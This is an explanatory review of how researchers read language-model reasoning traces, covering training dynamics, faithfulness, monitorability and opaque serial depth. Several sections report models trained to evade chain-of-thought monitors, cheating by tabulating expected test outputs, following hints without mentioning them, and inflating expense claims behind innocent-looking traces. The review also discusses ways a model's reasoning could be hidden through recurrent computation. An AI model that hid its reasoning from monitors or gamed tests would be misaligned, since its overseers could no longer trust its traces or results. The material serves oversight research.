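# Reading the reasoning traces of language models to follow training and detect failure and recovery

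## What a reasoning trace is and what readers look for in it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. For a mathematics problem, it tends to look like a student's rough work, with part of a calculation, a check, perhaps a change of plan, and then a result. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long traces before answering.

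The practice grew out of prompting, in which users got models to write out steps by asking for them or by showing a few worked examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) includes an early attempt to check the steps. It reports that of 50 traces that had led to correct answers on school mathematics problems, only one got there through wrong reasoning. The paper attributes this partly to the type of question, since a model rarely hits on the right number by luck, and predicts more lucky answers on tasks with fewer possible replies. The check compared the text with the mathematics but not with what the network had computed, and a valid written derivation may not be how the network got its answer.

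People read reasoning traces to check whether training is working, to see whether a model is stuck or recovering from a mistake, and to infer how it reached an answer. All three uses depend, to different degrees, on how closely the text reflects the computation behind the answer.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, a word ending or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This random draw, called sampling, is why the same question can produce a different trace each time.

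Temperature is a number that divides the scores before the formula turns them into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 94% and 6%, and at temperature 2 they become roughly 67% and 33%. Raising the temperature makes the text less predictable because the model picks unlikely tokens more often.

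Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log p, summed over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when two are equally likely. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while answering competition mathematics questions. At about half the positions, entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was almost certain. Only a fifth of positions had entropy above 0.672, which is close to the value for two equally likely tokens. Many of the low-entropy tokens were word endings or pieces of formulas. The high-entropy tokens included "wait", "however" and "suppose".

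Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks, places where the reasoning could take a different direction. An experiment gives this some support, since lowering the temperature only at those positions hurt the model's scores more than lowering it at all the other positions. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve to plan the solution, although most planning tokens do have high entropy. Many high-entropy tokens are places where the model could have phrased the same thing differently. High entropy at a "wait" therefore means that the text could easily have continued another way, but does not necessarily mean that the network was choosing between two approaches.

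After the software draws a token, it adds that token to the text, and the network processes the longer text to produce the next set of probabilities. Everything the model writes therefore becomes part of its input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves from earlier layers of the network to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes something down and then reads it. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which the paper compares to working memory. Short calculations may fit inside the layers, so the argument does not apply to them, and it does not guarantee that everything relevant is written in the text.

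### How training shapes the trace

Most reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), whose authors took an existing training method, in which a second model scores the answers, and put an automatic check in the scorer's place. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a simple case: the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a program extracts the final number from the model's response, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks the check runs the code against test cases. Training repeats a short cycle:

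1. The model samples several answers to each question in a batch, each with its own trace.
2. A program checks the final answers and assigns the rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that the text of the better answers becomes more probable and the text of the worse ones less so.
4. Every so often the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands, and the cycle goes on.

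Checkpoints let researchers study training through traces by comparing early and late copies of the model on the same material. Wang and colleagues compared high-entropy positions and found that, after 1,360 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model still shared about 87% of them with the model it was trained from.

A common algorithm for the third step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method it modifies needs an extra network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO drops the critic and compares the model's answers to a question with one another. An answer's score is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*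 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with groups of 16 answers, sampled at temperature 1. If the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A single right answer among 16 scores about +3.8. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only questions that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

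In its usual form, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, so it reinforces a "wait" that rescued the calculation as much as one that didn't help, provided the final answer was right. Guo and colleagues rewarded only a correct answer and the required layout, not the reasoning itself. Training of this kind favours whatever text tends to come before correct answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) argues that training shapes the trace to produce a rewarded output, while an observer later uses it to predict something about that output. Ordinary training doesn't reward preserving details that only the observer needs.

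### One trace and its readers

Consider an invented trace for the question "What is 17 × 24?"

> 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 78. Wait, 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408.

A program that counts words records 21 words and symbols and one reflection word, "wait". It can do this for millions of traces with little computation, but its counts would be the same if the model had started with 68 and wrongly changed it to 78.

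A language-model judge, a second model instructed to label the steps, does better on that point. It records an error, a correction, and that the correction helped. A person reading the trace comes away with a plausible account in which the model split 24 into 20 and 4, got the second product wrong, noticed the mistake, and added the two products.

None of them can tell whether the network had settled on 408 before it wrote the steps. It may have had no answer until it processed its own 340 and 68, in which case it would have written 418 without the correction. Or it may already have had 408 from the question alone, perhaps because the product was common in its training data, and written the steps, including the slip, because such text usually comes before an answer. In that case it would have written 408 even if it had left the 78 uncorrected. The trace is identical in both cases, so readers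 cannot tell them apart by reading it more carefully.

Experiments can measure how much each step in a trace affects the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut traces off after each step, had the model finish them 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The change in that count from one cut to the next is the effect of the step between them. In one geometry trace, two self-checks read almost alike, and both began "Alternatively, maybe". Rechecking the problem setup made no difference, but checking the coordinates of a single point uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

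Du and colleagues then asked language-model judges to pick out the steps that mattered from the text alone. Capable judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained for the task came close to that limit on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but recovered only a small part of the signal on traces that ended in a right answer. The 17 × 24 trace ended in a right answer, so the judgment that the correction helped is less reliable than it seems.

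Resampling doesn't fully settle the matter either. In the same experiments, turning on the "thinking" mode of a small Qwen3 model raised the share of responses in which the correct answer was the likely outcome from the first step, from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. That seems too strong, because the measurement shows only that the model reliably reaches the answer from that point, and it may do so through steps it has yet to write. A competent model that had written nothing yet would go on to reach 408 nearly every time, whether it remembered the product or worked it out in the text.

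### What each use requires of the text

Following training requires signs that keep their meaning as the model changes. If an early checkpoint writes "wait" mainly when it has made an error and a late one writes it out of habit, a rising count of the word reflects a change of style. When people or judges read the traces, the text also has to stay legible, meaning easy to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades legibility from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the question) to 4 (entirely understandable). A trace can score 4 and still be confused or wrong. The paper separately grades coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Converting a trace to Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, makes it illegible but removes no steps.

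Emmons and colleagues used a separate language model to grade the legibility of reasoning traces from five 2025 models on hard questions. The models averaged between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum score, and some of the few deductions were for "repetitive and circular" reasoning. However, the researchers graded only traces that ended in a correct answer, which was sensible for their purpose but leaves out the attempts in which a model is most likely to have got stuck.

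Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a given property of a model's behaviour from the evidence available, and a reader needs it to spot stuck or recovering reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, make this testable by requiring a given kind of monitor to detect the property in new cases more accurately than a baseline does. For example, Korbak and colleagues note that models exploiting a flaw in their reward often write something like "Let's hack", which a monitor can flag without knowing whether the rest of the trace is accurate. For stuck reasoning, the equivalent test is whether someone who reads the first half of a trace can predict a wrong answer better than someone who always guesses the more common outcome.

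Monitoring can fail because the reader isn't good enough. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade another model's analyses of security flaws in code, with the code and the reference answer in view. For the main model they studied, the jury's grades were exactly right for 42% of the analyses, while calling every analysis correct would have been right for 53%. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well on the same material, but the jury agreed only slightly with either.

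Reading a trace can also fail because the information is missing. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its traces. After this training, the monitor caught 1.4% of the model's cheating solutions. Further training that rewarded traces for being informative about the output, with a limit on how far the model's behaviour could shift, raised this to 37.4%. Training that rewarded longer traces instead reached 3.9%, so a longer trace does not necessarily reveal more.

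Inferring how a model reached its answer is the most demanding use of a trace because it requires faithfulness, the degree to which the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues count a step as faithful if the network's internal activations encode what the step says and that encoding contributes to the output. The 17 × 24 trace is faithful if the network used the written 68 to compute 408, and unfaithful if it had the product all along, but the trace is equally legible in both cases. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet fully read a network's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as altering the prompt or the trace and checking how the answer responds.

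Successful monitoring doesn't show that a trace is faithful. In a second study, Li and colleagues added hints that appealed to an authority to factual questions, and a monitor correctly distinguished cases where the model's answer changed from those where it didn't. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the trace may have added nothing. Seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour, which leaves open whether the traces were faithful.

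All of this requires the trace itself, and some companies release only a summary. Li and colleagues warn that summarizing can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A summary of the example above might say only that the model multiplied 17 by 20 and by 4 and added the results. The word counter would then find no reflection words, and the judge would find no mistake.

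## Theory: when written steps carry the computation and when they need not

Many people working at once can speed up some calculations but not others. They can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. But suppose they have to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, and repeat this a thousand times. Each round needs the result of the one before, and nobody has found a general shortcut.

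A transformer does a lot of work in parallel in each layer, but it has a fixed number of layers. So when a computation needs a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to write intermediate results in the trace.

### What the proofs establish

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. They kept the number of layers and the numerical precision fixed as the input grew. Without a trace, such a transformer can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, because it can in effect evaluate the gates in order and write down each result.

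The paper also tests small transformers. A single layer was enough to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, which is easy to do in parallel. Harder tasks included iterated squaring and tracking the order of a few objects through a list of shuffles. On these, networks that wrote no trace needed many layers or failed, while networks that wrote one needed only a small number of layers to succeed.

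A very short trace adds little. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, collects results for several idealized versions of the network:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
| --- | --- |
| About log n | Only what constant-depth circuits can compute |
| About n | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that takes more than quadratic time |
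| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

For transformers whose precision grows with the input, the advantage of a trace depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about circuits. The results also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't give the input length at which a particular model starts to need its trace. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, point out that a network may be able to use written steps in principle but not learn to during training.

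The proofs don't require the tokens to mean anything in English. Their constructions typically use tokens to record the state of an abstract machine, and any consistent code would work. So the theory shows that some hard tasks need tokens, but not that a person could read those tokens.

### How deep a single pass can go

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much computation a model can do between one readable piece of text and the next. They break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain of dependent operations. For example, a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of nine. The first layer takes two operations, a multiplication and a simple function. The second takes four, because it multiplies, adds the four products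 in two rounds and applies the function. The output takes three, a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

By the same method, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has a depth of at most 4,490 and the largest at most 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's bound. These are upper bounds because a cleverer arrangement of the same computation might be shallower. Depth is measured in additions and multiplications, so a depth of 11,662 amounts to far fewer steps of reasoning that a person would recognize.

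The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it over as many as 48 rounds, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculate that the model is about 1.1 times as deep as a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable. If they don't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

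*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting tokens as readable if the model first learned them from material that people can understand, and if nobody has since added new symbols or trained the model to use the tokens as a different kind of data. Tokens still count as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it garbles the trace. Researchers can therefore calculate a model's opaque serial depth before training starts, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text. By this rule, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly over recent years. A model that feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing tokens would have a far greater depth, because every hidden step adds the depth of another full pass.

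Some developers may already be moving away from a fixed number of layers. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, September 2026) describes reports that part of OpenAI's Astra model runs the same layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

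*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (Baert, 2026) argues that this assurance leaves a gap. Models keep a cache of internal results for earlier tokens. In an ordinary transformer, results from late layers never reach early layers through this cache, but some looped designs reuse its slots to save memory. With ten loops and five slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, and the first loop on the next token then reads the sixth loop's result. Reasoning could continue this way from token to token while the visible text was filler. OpenAI had not disclosed how Astra's cache works, and one commenter thought that the company's public statements would border on lies if Astra shared its cache like this. Baert's objection is a reason to ask for more detail about the design, but it is not evidence that Astra's cache carries hidden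 reasoning.

### Tokens as stored state

Even in an ordinary transformer, a token can carry part of the computation without explaining it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would write what you needed to continue, perhaps leaving out calculations you did in your head and using abbreviations only you understood.

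They illustrate both problems with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A formula produces each number from all the earlier ones, so a program using it needs the first five to compute 42. But the five numbers don't reveal the formula, and a program could leave some of them unwritten and recompute them when needed. Another program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, adding 10 whenever it writes a number and subtracting 10 whenever it reads one. It would work equally well, but anyone who took the written numbers to be the values it was using would be wrong.

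In the 17 × 24 trace, then, the written 68 could be a result that the network stored and used later, whether it recalled 68 or got it by doubling 34. The trace would be faithful about the result but would not show which method the network used.

The Catalan example shows only that a private code is possible, so it can't establish Levy and colleagues' further conclusion that traces are not faithful explanations. Models first learn to write by predicting human text, and Korbak and colleagues argue that this gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that an elaborate code might require extra computation and go against what the model learned from human text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that people often write out their reasoning in full, so a model that imitates them may produce a real explanation as well as a record of results. Experiments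 are needed to tell whether a model writes in a private code or explains its reasoning, and the answer could change with training.

### Two paths from the prompt to the answer

While a model writes its answer, it can read both the trace and the original prompt. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, therefore distinguish two paths by which information from the prompt can reach the answer, one through the trace and one direct. If the direct path carries something important, the trace may look fine and still omit what determined the answer.

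They define three properties of a faithful trace, writing P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace settles the answer. The remaining uncertainty, H(A | C), is low.
- **Completeness:** the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the trace contains, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the trace, so altering the trace alters the answer.

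Suppose a model has memorized the product 17 × 24 but writes out the multiplication anyway. Its trace is sufficient because it ends in 408, but it isn't necessary if the model would still answer 408 after someone changed the numbers in the trace. Now suppose the prompt asks for the product in dozens, the trace contains only "17 × 24 = 408", and the model answers 34. This trace is necessary because changing 408 in it would change the answer. But it is incomplete because the request for dozens affected the answer without appearing in the trace. A measurement can therefore show that information bypassed the trace even when no deception is involved.

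Under these definitions, a fully sufficient trace is also complete, because the prompt can't add information about an answer that the trace already determines. The two properties therefore aren't quite logically independent, although Jia and colleagues call them that. The measured versions can still disagree because they use different models and methods.

The researchers measure sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate model and calculating how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two properties, they hide either the prompt or the trace from the model while it answers and compare its probabilities with those it gives when nothing is hidden. They also use gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token's internal representation, then calculate the share of this sensitivity that comes from the prompt and the share from the trace.

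They checked the measures on difficult science questions with hints, keeping only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four large language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence, and found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen's traces also scored as more faithful on the sufficiency measure and the gradient measures, but the necessity measure that hides the trace ranked the models in the opposite order. This is a fairly weak check, because a measure that ranked two models at random would be right half the time. The gradient measures also add up sensitivity over tokens, so a longer trace could get a larger share just because it has more tokens.

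The training experiments are more informative. One trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic prompts that each included a hint, and three in four hints were correct. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them in the trace. Jia and colleagues tried four changes to the training update without changing the rewards. CoT Gradient, which worked most consistently, let only the positions in the trace contribute directly to weight changes. All four made the model mention the hint much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it noticeably more accurate when the hint was wrong.

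In a second experiment, models repaired faulty programs and earned reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Nearly all their programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. The table almost never appeared in the trace after ordinary training, but it appeared much more often with CoT Gradient and two of the other changes. None of these three changes stopped the cheating. In the paper's example, the more transparent traces still begin with generic remarks about bugs and then draft the table as code. A monitor could catch the table there, but it could also find it in the final program.

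In a third test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without hints. When they later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. But after CoT Gradient, its traces referred to the hint, at least implicitly, in about 90% of the cases where it followed one, while such references became rarer under ordinary training.

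### Text that happened to accompany reward

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on an online forum, argues that training often won't remove text that the model doesn't use. When an answer is rewarded, reinforcement learning also strengthens phrases that didn't contribute to it, so those phrases can become habitual.

The post's main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications. Training rewards it for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans, but the model is not told this. Early on, it might approve a Canadian by chance after writing several sentences about income and education. The reward strengthens those sentences along with the decision. Meanwhile, the model gradually learns to respond to nationality, which it can do within a single pass as it gives its answer. Writing "the applicant is Canadian" in the trace would also lead to the right decision, but it earns no extra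 reward once the internal rule works. The sentences about income and education stay because training puts no pressure on the model to drop them.

Andy Arditi, who had created the loan experiment with colleagues, tested this by making the trained model answer with no trace. Its decisions matched the hidden rule 99.5% of the time with a trace and 73.6% without one, or 81.3% when the prompt also no longer asked for reasoning. The post presents this as evidence that the model can do most of the computation internally, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That may overstate what the model can do without a trace. If the rule approves about half the applicants, guessing would score 50%, so the model lost roughly a third to a half of its advantage over chance. The format may explain some of that loss, but some decisions may have depended on the trace.

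Variants of the experiment support the claim about what training reinforces. When the hidden rule was to approve applicants with positive net income, mentioning income tended to lead to the right decision from the start. When the rule was to approve those with *negative* net income, mentioning it tended to lead to the wrong decision, because the model would reason that a high income was good. Traces that ignored or downplayed income did better, and training reinforced them. Across the rules that Arditi and colleagues tried, training generally increased mentions of an attribute if using it was originally associated with correct answers and reduced them if it was associated with wrong ones. This explains why the resulting trace leaves out the real reason for the decision, without assuming that the model is concealing anything.

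One reader of the post doubted that useless text would survive if training rewarded only the outcome, penalized length and used the same kind of input as the later test. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but worried that the model might then encode hidden meanings in fewer words. Another reader asked about a 20-line proof that won't fit in a single pass. The author expected that the model could do perhaps five lines' worth of work in one pass but would still write all 20. That seems the right way to reconcile the argument with the limit on serial depth, since a long trace can be necessary even if it contains many unnecessary sentences.

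A third commenter described a model that filed expense claims and was rewarded for larger payments but penalized for openly planning to lie. It learned to inflate the numbers while writing innocent-looking traces, and it kept inflating them when the commenter deleted the trace. But the commenter failed to produce a model that needed to plan its cheating in the trace and still got past the monitor. The report is informal, but it fits the idea that hiding is much easier when a model can do the task without writing out its reasoning.

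### When rewards damage the trace

The vestigial account covers training in which the reward does not depend on the text of the trace. Developers sometimes reward or penalize that text too. In some experiments this made traces less informative, while in others it did little harm. A framework from 2026 is meant to predict, before training starts, which will happen. It separates the reward for the output, which shapes the computation the model has to perform, from the reward for the text of the trace, and compares the requirements of the two.

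The two conflict if text that scores well cannot describe the computation needed to produce the output. For example, Anwar and colleagues trained a programming model to evade its monitor, and it could cheat and still pass the monitor only by writing about something else.

If a model is rewarded for writing its trace in capital letters, the trace can still show that the model is about to cheat. The framework calls such rewards orthogonal and predicts that they will not affect monitorability. A reward for the text is aligned if earning it also helps the model reach a good output, as when training rewards sound steps in a derivation. The framework predicts that aligned rewards will make the trace more informative.

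Tests of the framework used two tasks, inserting a hidden weakness, or backdoor, into code and keeping track of a series of coin flips. The models learned from different pairs of rewards, through either reinforcement learning or feedback in their prompts. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. For the coin flips, a length penalty counted as a conflict because it pushed the model into abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. Conflicting rewards were also markedly harder to learn, which may explain why some earlier attempts to train models to hide their reasoning had little effect.

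The framework assumes a model whose trace is already transparent and focuses on tasks where the trace is important to the computation. Its predictions are less reliable outside those conditions. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can obscure a trace even when the monitor sees only the output. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking traces too. And because the output depends on the text before it, a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. In the hinted arithmetic of Jia and colleagues, the reward also depended only on the answer, and the model still learned to follow hints that it rarely mentioned. Leaving the trace out of the reward removes one source of conflict, but it doesn't ensure that the trace will show what the answer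 depends on.

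## Training records: trace length and counts of reflection words

The best-known record of traces changing during training comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had learned to continue text but had not been trained further to answer questions. Over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on their length.

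Guo and colleagues interpret the longer answers as a sign that the model was learning to check its work and explore alternatives. If they are right, a program could check whether training is working by measuring length and counting a few words. But later studies found that traces can get longer and contain more reflection words for reasons that have little to do with better reasoning.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero record

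To track self-checking, Guo and colleagues asked three experts for reflection words and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose 5- to 7-fold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The researchers conclude that the model learned particular forms of reflection at particular stages.

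Guo and colleagues also tracked accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. One would expect checking and backtracking to help most on hard problems, so these gains are consistent with the rise in reflection words. However, they did not split the word counts by difficulty or by whether the answer was right, so the records show only that accuracy and reflection words rose during the same run.

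The growth in length may also account for the rise in reflection words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared the base model with the finished DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 MATH problems. The average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, both by about eightfold. If the answers in which Guo and colleagues counted words grew by a similar factor, reflection words became no more common relative to length, and perhaps slightly rarer. Their list also includes "but", "however" and "evaluate", which are common in mathematical writing that involves no self-checking.

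A higher limit on answer length may explain the spike in "wait" better than a stage in the model's development does. Guo and colleagues capped answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit. They report that accuracy and length both jumped as a result, and "wait" spiked at about the same point.

They illustrate the change with what they call an "aha moment" from a partly trained version of the model. Asked to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, and then writes: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The algebra shown before the interruption is correct, and afterwards the model starts again by squaring both sides. The published excerpt omits some text and stops before the answer, so it isn't clear whether the model had found a mistake.

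### Language mixing

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single trace. Guo and colleagues suspect this happened because the base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. When they trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. For an English question, a trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 would receive a reward of 0.9.

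A 7-billion-parameter model trained without this reward mixed languages more and more as training went on, while the same model trained with it kept its language consistent. Mathematics scores were about the same with and without the reward, but coding scores were slightly lower with it.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a model on logic puzzles and found that responses containing words from other languages generally earned lower rewards. Neither this result nor the coding result establishes whether mixing languages helps a model reason. The drop in coding performance was small, and a hard puzzle could cause both more mixing and more mistakes.

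For someone reading the trace, the reward probably does more good than harm. It makes the text easier to read, and it shouldn't force the model to leave anything out, since a model can usually write out the same calculation in either language.

### Where the reflection words come from

Guo and colleagues describe self-checking as emerging during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting model for that training. Its responses already included "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". In one response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

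The base model's training data may explain this. Guo and colleagues say they did not deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They also say the data included a large volume of reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning could therefore make an existing habit more common rather than having to create one.

Such habits are hard to count. Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" off their keyword list because these produced too many false matches. The stricter list still produced some. In one response, "check again" was an instruction to test the next value of k. They therefore counted a response as reflective only if it contained a keyword and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, also classified it as reflective. GPT-4o-mini made mistakes too, such as labelling a routine move to the next multiple of 4 as reflection.

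Model families also favour different phrases. Llama models often wrote "think again", and "re-evaluate" was common in Qwen models but never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses. A word list that works for one family can therefore undercount reflection in another. Reflection also did not reliably go with success. On nearly half the questions tested, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reflective responses were no more accurate than its others.

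In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They sampled answers to MATH problems from 120 models and checkpoints and counted occurrences of the word per 1,000 tokens. Some of their results are below.

| Model and training | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
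| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B: reinforcement learning from a base without the word | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: reinforcement learning from a base without the word | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: training on another model's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B: mid-training, on data that included reasoning traces | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
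| OLMo-3 7B: reinforcement learning from a base that already had the word | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote "wait", and other openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", didn't replace it. By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on reasoning traces picked up the word. The exception opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, which suggests that models copy whatever habits their training text contains.

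The one model that acquired "wait" through reinforcement learning started from a base model that had written the word once in 434,190 tokens. After training, it wrote "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a very rare word fairly common. This may also have happened in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, since "wait" could be nearly absent from ordinary samples and still turn up when Liu and colleagues searched thousands of responses.

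When a base model already uses a reflection word, how much reinforcement learning changes the word's frequency depends on the training setup. The developers' own reinforcement learning more than doubled the frequency in OLMo-3, but GRPO on the same base model, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, did not multiply it. A rising count can therefore reflect the choice of training settings.

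The accuracy gains in the table also call for some caution. Liu and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of one set of MATH problems when given only the question, but none when the question was wrapped in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's prompt. Kou and colleagues' run from that base started at 16.9%, so much of the rise to 76.0% may have come from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed. Kou and colleagues' results show that large gains don't require the word "wait", but they are weaker evidence about whether a model can learn to solve much harder problems without some written form of self-checking.

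### Why traces grow longer

A model may write more because longer reasoning leads to more correct answers. In that case, growing length does reflect learning. But Liu and colleagues argue that the usual GRPO formula can also lengthen traces by itself. If we leave out the limits on how far each update can go, training tries to maximize

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ Aᵢ rᵢₜ

Here G is the number of answers in the group, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and Aᵢ is that answer's score. The ratio rᵢₜ is the new probability of token t divided by its old probability. Each token's weight is therefore the answer's score divided by its length, Aᵢ/|oᵢ|.

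Suppose a wrong answer has a score of −1, divided evenly among its tokens. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and the model's wrong answers get longer. Training favours short right answers, because a score of +1 gives each token 0.01 in the 100-token answer and only 0.001 in the 1,000-token one.

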